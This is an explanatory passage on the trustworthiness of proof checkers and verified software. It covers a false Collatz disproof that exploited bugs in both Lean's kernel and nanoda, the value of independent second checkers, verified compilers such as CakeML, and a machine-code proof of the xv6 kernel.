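The false Collatz disproof shows why such figures are too optimistic. It passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that the proof was built to exploit both. The bug in nanoda had been fixed a week earlier, but the test used an older version. Nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of the three bugs OpenAI reported, because nanoda contained the same mistake.

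A second checker still makes an attack harder, since the attacker needs a proof that gets past both. To benefit, users have to keep both checkers up to date and choose ones that share as little code and ancestry as possible. Philipp's project has two checkers for most of its certificate formats, but nearly all its agents used the same language model, which could make the same mistake in both. Using a different model to write one checker in each pair would reduce that risk. The main drawback of a second verifier for source code is that both tools have to support every language feature the program uses.

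### Verified compilers and machine code

A verified compiler comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code does. CompCert is a verified compiler for C, and CakeML is one for a language in the ML family. Developers used CakeML to build cake_lpr, a certificate checker whose proof covers its machine code. Philipp's checker, which relies on the ordinary Rust compiler, was about eight times faster than cake_lpr in tests on 29 proofs. Some of that gap may come from the checkers' designs, so the tests don't isolate the slowdown from using a verified compiler.

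The xv6 proof covers the bytes of the finished kernel, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. A compiler error, whatever its cause, would make the proof fail. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of the kernel. The work took 102 days, including the time to build the underlying framework.

The proof still depends on the processor model, the Rocq proof assistant and the wording of the top-level theorem. The machine must also run the same bytes that the researchers verified. A trusted startup program can confirm this by comparing the kernel's cryptographic hash with a stored one.
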